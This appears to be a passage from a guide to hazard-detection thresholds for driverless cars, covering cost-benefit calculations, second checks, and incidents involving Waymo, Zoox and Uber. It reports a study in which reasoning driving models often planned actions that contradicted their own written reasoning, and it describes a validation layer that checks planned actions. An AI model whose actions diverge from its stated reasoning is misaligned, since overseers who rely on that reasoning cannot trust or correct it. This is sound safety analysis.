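| $1,000 | $76 million | −$800 million |
| $20,000 | −$115 million | −$19.8 billion |

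If a response costs $20, the agent should respond every time, with or without an alarm, because the base rate of 1 in 10,000 is already ten times the threshold. A response that cheap should be part of normal behaviour. For instance, a car could pass every parked van near a school a little more slowly. If a response costs $20,000, the threshold is 1%, but an alarm raises the probability of a real hazard only to 0.43%, so the agent should ignore the alarms. This detector is useful only for responses that cost between about $115 and $8,600.

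Builders can also move the detector's threshold. Lowering it is worthwhile as long as

extra hazards caught · (L − C) > extra false alarms · C

With a response that costs $1,000, catching one more real hazard pays for 1,999 more false alarms.

### Adding a second check

A second check, slower or more expensive, can examine the cases that the first check flags. Suppose the second check recognises 90% of the real hazards it examines and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless cases. The table compares three arrangements over the same million cases. In the last row, the first check has a lower threshold, so it catches 90% of hazards and flags 20% of harmless cases. All the rates except the 43% and 1% are invented.

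| Arrangement | Cases sent to the second check | Hazards caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict first check alone | 0 | 43 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| Strict first check, then second check | 10,042 | 39 | 500 | 7.2% |
| Loose first check, then second check | 200,070 | 81 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

A second check after a strict first one removes 95% of the false alarms, but it can't recover the 57 hazards the first check misses. With a loose first check, the pair raises as many false alarms as the strict check alone and catches nearly twice as many hazards, but the second check must examine a fifth of all cases. McKenzie and colleagues' probes also caught considerably more at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which are tolerable if a false alarm triggers only further analysis.

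These figures assume that the two checks err independently. A harmless case that triggers a false alarm in the first check must be no more likely than any other harmless case to trigger one in the second, and the second check must be no worse at recognising the real hazards passed to it than other real hazards. Suppose both checks mistake steam from a manhole for smoke, and the second wrongly confirms 40% of the first's false alarms. The arrangement in the middle row would then produce 4,000 false alarms instead of 500, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Builders can detect shared errors like these by measuring the second check's error rate on the first check's false alarms, instead of on harmless cases in general.

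McKenzie and colleagues found some evidence that probes and language models make different errors. Combining the two worked better than using either alone at various computing budgets, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. Their system sent the language model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median. That makes sense when half the cases are high-stakes, because the doubtful cases then lie near the middle. But when only one case in 10,000 matters, the median case is almost certainly harmless, so the language model should check the cases with the highest scores instead.

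A second check also takes time. A car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in a second, so it may need to start responding before the check finishes.

### Choosing among responses

An agent usually has several possible responses, which differ in cost and in how they can fail.

| Response | Main cost | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A short delay | The hazard calls for a full stop, as flood water does |
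| Stop | Blocked traffic and the risk of a collision | The car stops in a dangerous place |
| Gather more information | Time, and perhaps a lower speed | The chance to act passes during the check |
| Ask a remote person | Staff time and waiting | Many cars ask at once, or the connection fails |
| Hand over to a person in the car | Constant attention from that person | The person isn't watching or has too little time |

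Each response has its own threshold. Suppose a real hazard would cause a loss of $2 million. Slowing the car down costs $1 and prevents half of the loss, while stopping it costs $100 and prevents 95%. Slowing down is better than carrying on once the probability of a real hazard exceeds 1 in a million. Stopping costs $99 more than slowing down and would prevent another $900,000 of loss, so it becomes the better choice at about 1 in 9,000. Between those probabilities, the car should slow down.

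Slowing down also gives the car time to gather information. Suppose the probability of a real hazard is 1 in 1,000, and stopping costs $1,000 and prevents the whole $2 million loss. Without more information, the car should stop, at a cost of $1,000. If a closer look would show for certain whether the hazard is real, the car would have to stop only one time in 1,000, at an average cost of $1. The look is therefore worth up to $999, provided the car can still stop afterwards. If the probability were 1 in a million, the car would carry on without more information, with an expected loss of $2, so the look would be worth less than $2.

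How long a car waits for a person to answer depends on how many other cars are asking. Suppose 50 staff can together answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises this to 300 a minute, 2,000 requests will be waiting after ten minutes, and a car that asks then will wait 20 minutes.

Waymo's cars depended on such requests during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. The company programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car will occasionally "request a confirmation check", according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day, but Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their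 hazard lights flashing. The company later announced a software update to handle power cuts better.

When a car sees one dark traffic signal, its perception could be at fault, so it makes sense to ask staff for confirmation. But hundreds of dark signals across a city almost certainly mean a power cut. A fleet that pooled its cars' observations could therefore send fewer requests during a power cut, when staff have the least time to answer them.

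### The cost of stopping

Stopping, a natural response to uncertainty, can create its own hazard. On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Understanding AI, it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Two buses and two passenger vehicles came up the ramp and passed it safely, according to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV moved out to pass the car and touched a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through the railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in it reported back pain but declined to go to hospital.

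Nobody hit the Waymo, so a record of the car's collisions would have left out the harm. The danger also grew the longer the car stayed, because another driver came up the ramp about every 28 seconds and had to get around it. Driving on slowly to the next exit would have been risky too, but the car should have compared that risk with the risk of staying where it was.

To see how often such mistakes contribute to crashes, a reporter for Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026. Each had caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The circumstances suggest that the Waymo stopped too readily in only some of these crashes. The last column below is an assessment based on the review's descriptions.

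| What happened | Crashes | Could too much caution explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind at a stop sign or light | 24 | Unlikely, since any driver has to stop there |
| Hit from behind while moving | 13 | Only if the Waymo braked needlessly |
| Hit from behind while yielding | 6 | Only if it had no need to yield |
| Hit from behind while picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 | Possibly, if it stopped in a bad place |
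| Hit from behind in a line of stopped cars | 1 | No |
| Hit from another direction while stopped | 12 | Possibly, if it stopped in a bad place |
| Hit from another direction while moving | 12 | Unlikely |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 | Yes for US 101, but not for the other |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 | Possibly for some |

Caution probably doesn't explain 25 of the 48 rear-end crashes. It could have contributed to some of the other 23, but the review found only a couple of cases of possible "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for something that isn't there. In one, the Waymo stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. In another crash, a Waymo had stopped in a no-stopping zone in San Francisco.

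The descriptions come from Waymo's own reports, and the review doesn't compare them with how often human-driven cars are hit from behind in the same traffic, so it can't show whether Waymos are hit more often. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and that lower total includes any injury crashes caused by the cars' caution.

Needless braking also affects companies other than Waymo. In 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists rear-ended them, according to CBS News' *NHTSA investigating Waymo robotaxi crashes, other possible traffic violations*. Both motorcyclists had minor injuries. ABC News' *US investigating Waymo autonomous vehicles after reports of crashes* mentions investigations of automatic braking systems in ordinary cars from Tesla,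 Honda and Fisker, which can also brake for no reason.

Crash statistics also leave out some of the harm caused by stopping. According to Fortune (2025), San Francisco's transport and fire officials reported dozens of stopped robotaxis in the months before state regulators approved the service's expansion, and they worried about delays to emergency crews. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation in which city leaders in Austin, Texas, said that Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting. Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its rides. Even so, builders should include the harm of delaying an ambulance in C when they set the threshold for stopping.

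Whether a car should stay put after a collision depends on the situation. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ended up on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, climbed out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot as it braked and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A fixed rule to move or to stay put would fail in one of these cases, so the car needs to find out what is under it or ask someone who can.

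### Acting too late

Waymo's cars have also been too bold. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered a closed construction zone on US 101, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated incursions into construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Lowering a single threshold might have kept cars out of construction zones, but it could also have caused more stops like the one in October 2025. A better estimator, or different responses for different hazards, could reduce both kinds of error.

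The designers of a test car operated by Uber had deliberately delayed its response to limit false alarms. On 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the system recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system took her for | What the car did |
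|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | A vehicle outside its path | Drove on |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | A vehicle or an unknown object, stationary or in the next lane | Drove on |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 mph | A bicycle, stationary and then moving along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | An unknown object partly in its lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | A bicycle in its path | Held back emergency braking for one second |
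| 0.2 | 41 mph | A bicycle in its path | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

Uber had introduced the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the human operator was supposed to take over. The system didn't alert her when the delay began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. When the delay ended, the car still didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent the collision, not if it would just make the collision less severe.

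Under the rule p · L > C, such a delay is justified only under strong assumptions. If a needless emergency stop costs $1,000 on average and a justified one prevents a loss of $10 million, the car should brake if more than 1 in 10,000 of the emergencies it detects is real. A reliable human could change this calculation by making the car's own braking unnecessary. The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back an action may be reasonable in a system under development, but it found that Uber had removed several other protections that would have made this safer.

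Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could have served as a second check, because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. In a later reconstruction with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the collision or slowed significantly before it. Uber had also stopped using a second operator about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed videos of the remaining one. The NTSB notes that people monitor automated systems poorly and get worse at catching failures when failures are rare. A handover plan that depends on the operator's constant attention therefore becomes less reliable as the car improves.

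Removing the delay alone would not have slowed the car much, because the system also limited how quickly its braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking under that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the collision speed would have been about 23 mph.

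The car lost more time earlier, when it failed to predict the woman's path. Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators had met people crossing this way before, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

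Uber also removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and it reported no increase in false alarms afterwards. That suggests the delay may have been unnecessary, but the new tests ran at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, and Uber had changed other parts of the software too.

### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

An agent can also recognise a hazard and describe the right response without carrying it out. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* tested this on KITScenes LongTail, its dataset of unusual driving scenarios. Ten models generated written reasoning and then a planned path. In one example, the reasoning identified that the right side of the lane was closed and included a plan to slow down and steer slightly left, but the path continued straight ahead at the same speed.

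The researchers used a small classifier to extract the intended steering and acceleration from each model's reasoning and compared them with the planned path. Depending on the model, the two disagreed in 50% to 97% of scenarios. To find out which was better, they used a simple model of a car's motion to turn the stated actions into a path, then scored both paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the expert.

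| Model | Average score of its own path | Average score when it followed its reasoning | How often the reasoning won a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |

The reasoning was usually better than the action for eight of the ten models. The exceptions, the two Alpamayo models, planned the best paths. The better reasoning was not necessarily good, since a score of 4 corresponds to a safe path that ignores the driving instruction. The conversion into a path also loses information. Even the expert's own actions scored only 5.93 after it, so the test may understate how good the reasoning was.

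Removing the reasoning from four driving models hardly changed the quality of their planned paths. In the two Alpamayo models, the paths remained largely sensible even when the reasoning was made nonsensical. A written explanation that correctly identifies a hazard is therefore weak evidence that the car will respond to it. The tests didn't simulate how other traffic would react, so they measure the quality of plans more than the safety of driving. Builders should still score recognition and response separately, because retraining an estimator won't help a car whose planner doesn't use its output.

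One remedy is to check the planned action itself. Waymo says its cars have an independent, AI-based validation layer that compares every path the driving system proposes with physical limits and traffic laws. According to the company, the layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Such a layer could catch the mismatch between reasoning and action because it checks where the car is about to go.

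The company gives no figures for how often the layer rejects a path, how often those rejections are wrong, or how many dangerous paths it allows. It also doesn't explain how independent the layer is, so the layer could miss the same dangers as the planner, as the Critic may with the driving system. After a rejection, the car needs something safe to do. Arizona's 2018 rules for driverless test cars, which the NTSB describes, require them to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by coming to a complete stop. But a complete stop can itself be dangerous, as it was in a traffic lane on US 101.

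### What to record after alarms and misses

For each alarm, builders should record the score, the threshold, the software version, the result of any second check, the time of each step and the response. They should also record what happened to other road users for some time afterwards, since the US 101 crash happened more than two minutes after the car had stopped. For each miss, they should record the same details from the moment a response could first have helped. They can then use these records to find which part of the system to correct.

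| What the record shows | Example | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The score was low but the hazard was real | A new kind of hazard that looks ordinary | The estimator and its training data |
| The score was just below the threshold | A hazard that the estimator ranked fairly high | The threshold, if the extra false alarms are worth it |
| The alarm came in time but the response was too weak | Flood water in San Antonio | The choice of response |
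| The system held back its response | The last 1.2 seconds in Tempe | The delay and the braking limits |
| The response created a new danger | The stop on US 101 | The fallback and where the car may use it |
| The alarm was false | Braking for an emergency vehicle that may not exist | The estimator, or the second check |

A successful response can be hard to distinguish from a false alarm. If a car slows down beside a parked van and no child appears, the record doesn't show whether slowing down was worthwhile. Reviewers should judge the alarm by the risk at the time, which they can estimate by replaying the moment in a simulator.

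Builders can then compare C/L with the share of alarms that were real. Suppose 2 of 400 alarms (0.5%) in a certain range of scores were real. With so few real alarms, the true share could be from 0.06% to 1.8%. If the response costs $1,000 and prevents a loss of $2 million, the threshold is 0.05%, so even the lower figure justifies responding. If the response costs $20,000, the threshold is 1%, which is within that range, so the builders need more data.

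Misses are harder to find because they produce no alarm. In the example with a million cases, the detector misses 57 hazards among nearly 990,000 cases without an alarm, or about one in 17,000. A random sample of 10,000 of these cases would usually contain one miss or none. Reviewers can find more by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, then using importance-sampling weights to correct the estimated miss rate. They should also pick some cases purely at random, since a new kind of hazard may have a very low score. Complaints and reports from emergency services can reveal further misses, as well as harm from unnecessary stops.

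When builders see a reason in the records to change a setting, they can first run the old and new settings on the same stored cases, then introduce the change gradually. After the Tempe crash, Uber similarly shortened the one-second delay and tested the effect before removing the delay.
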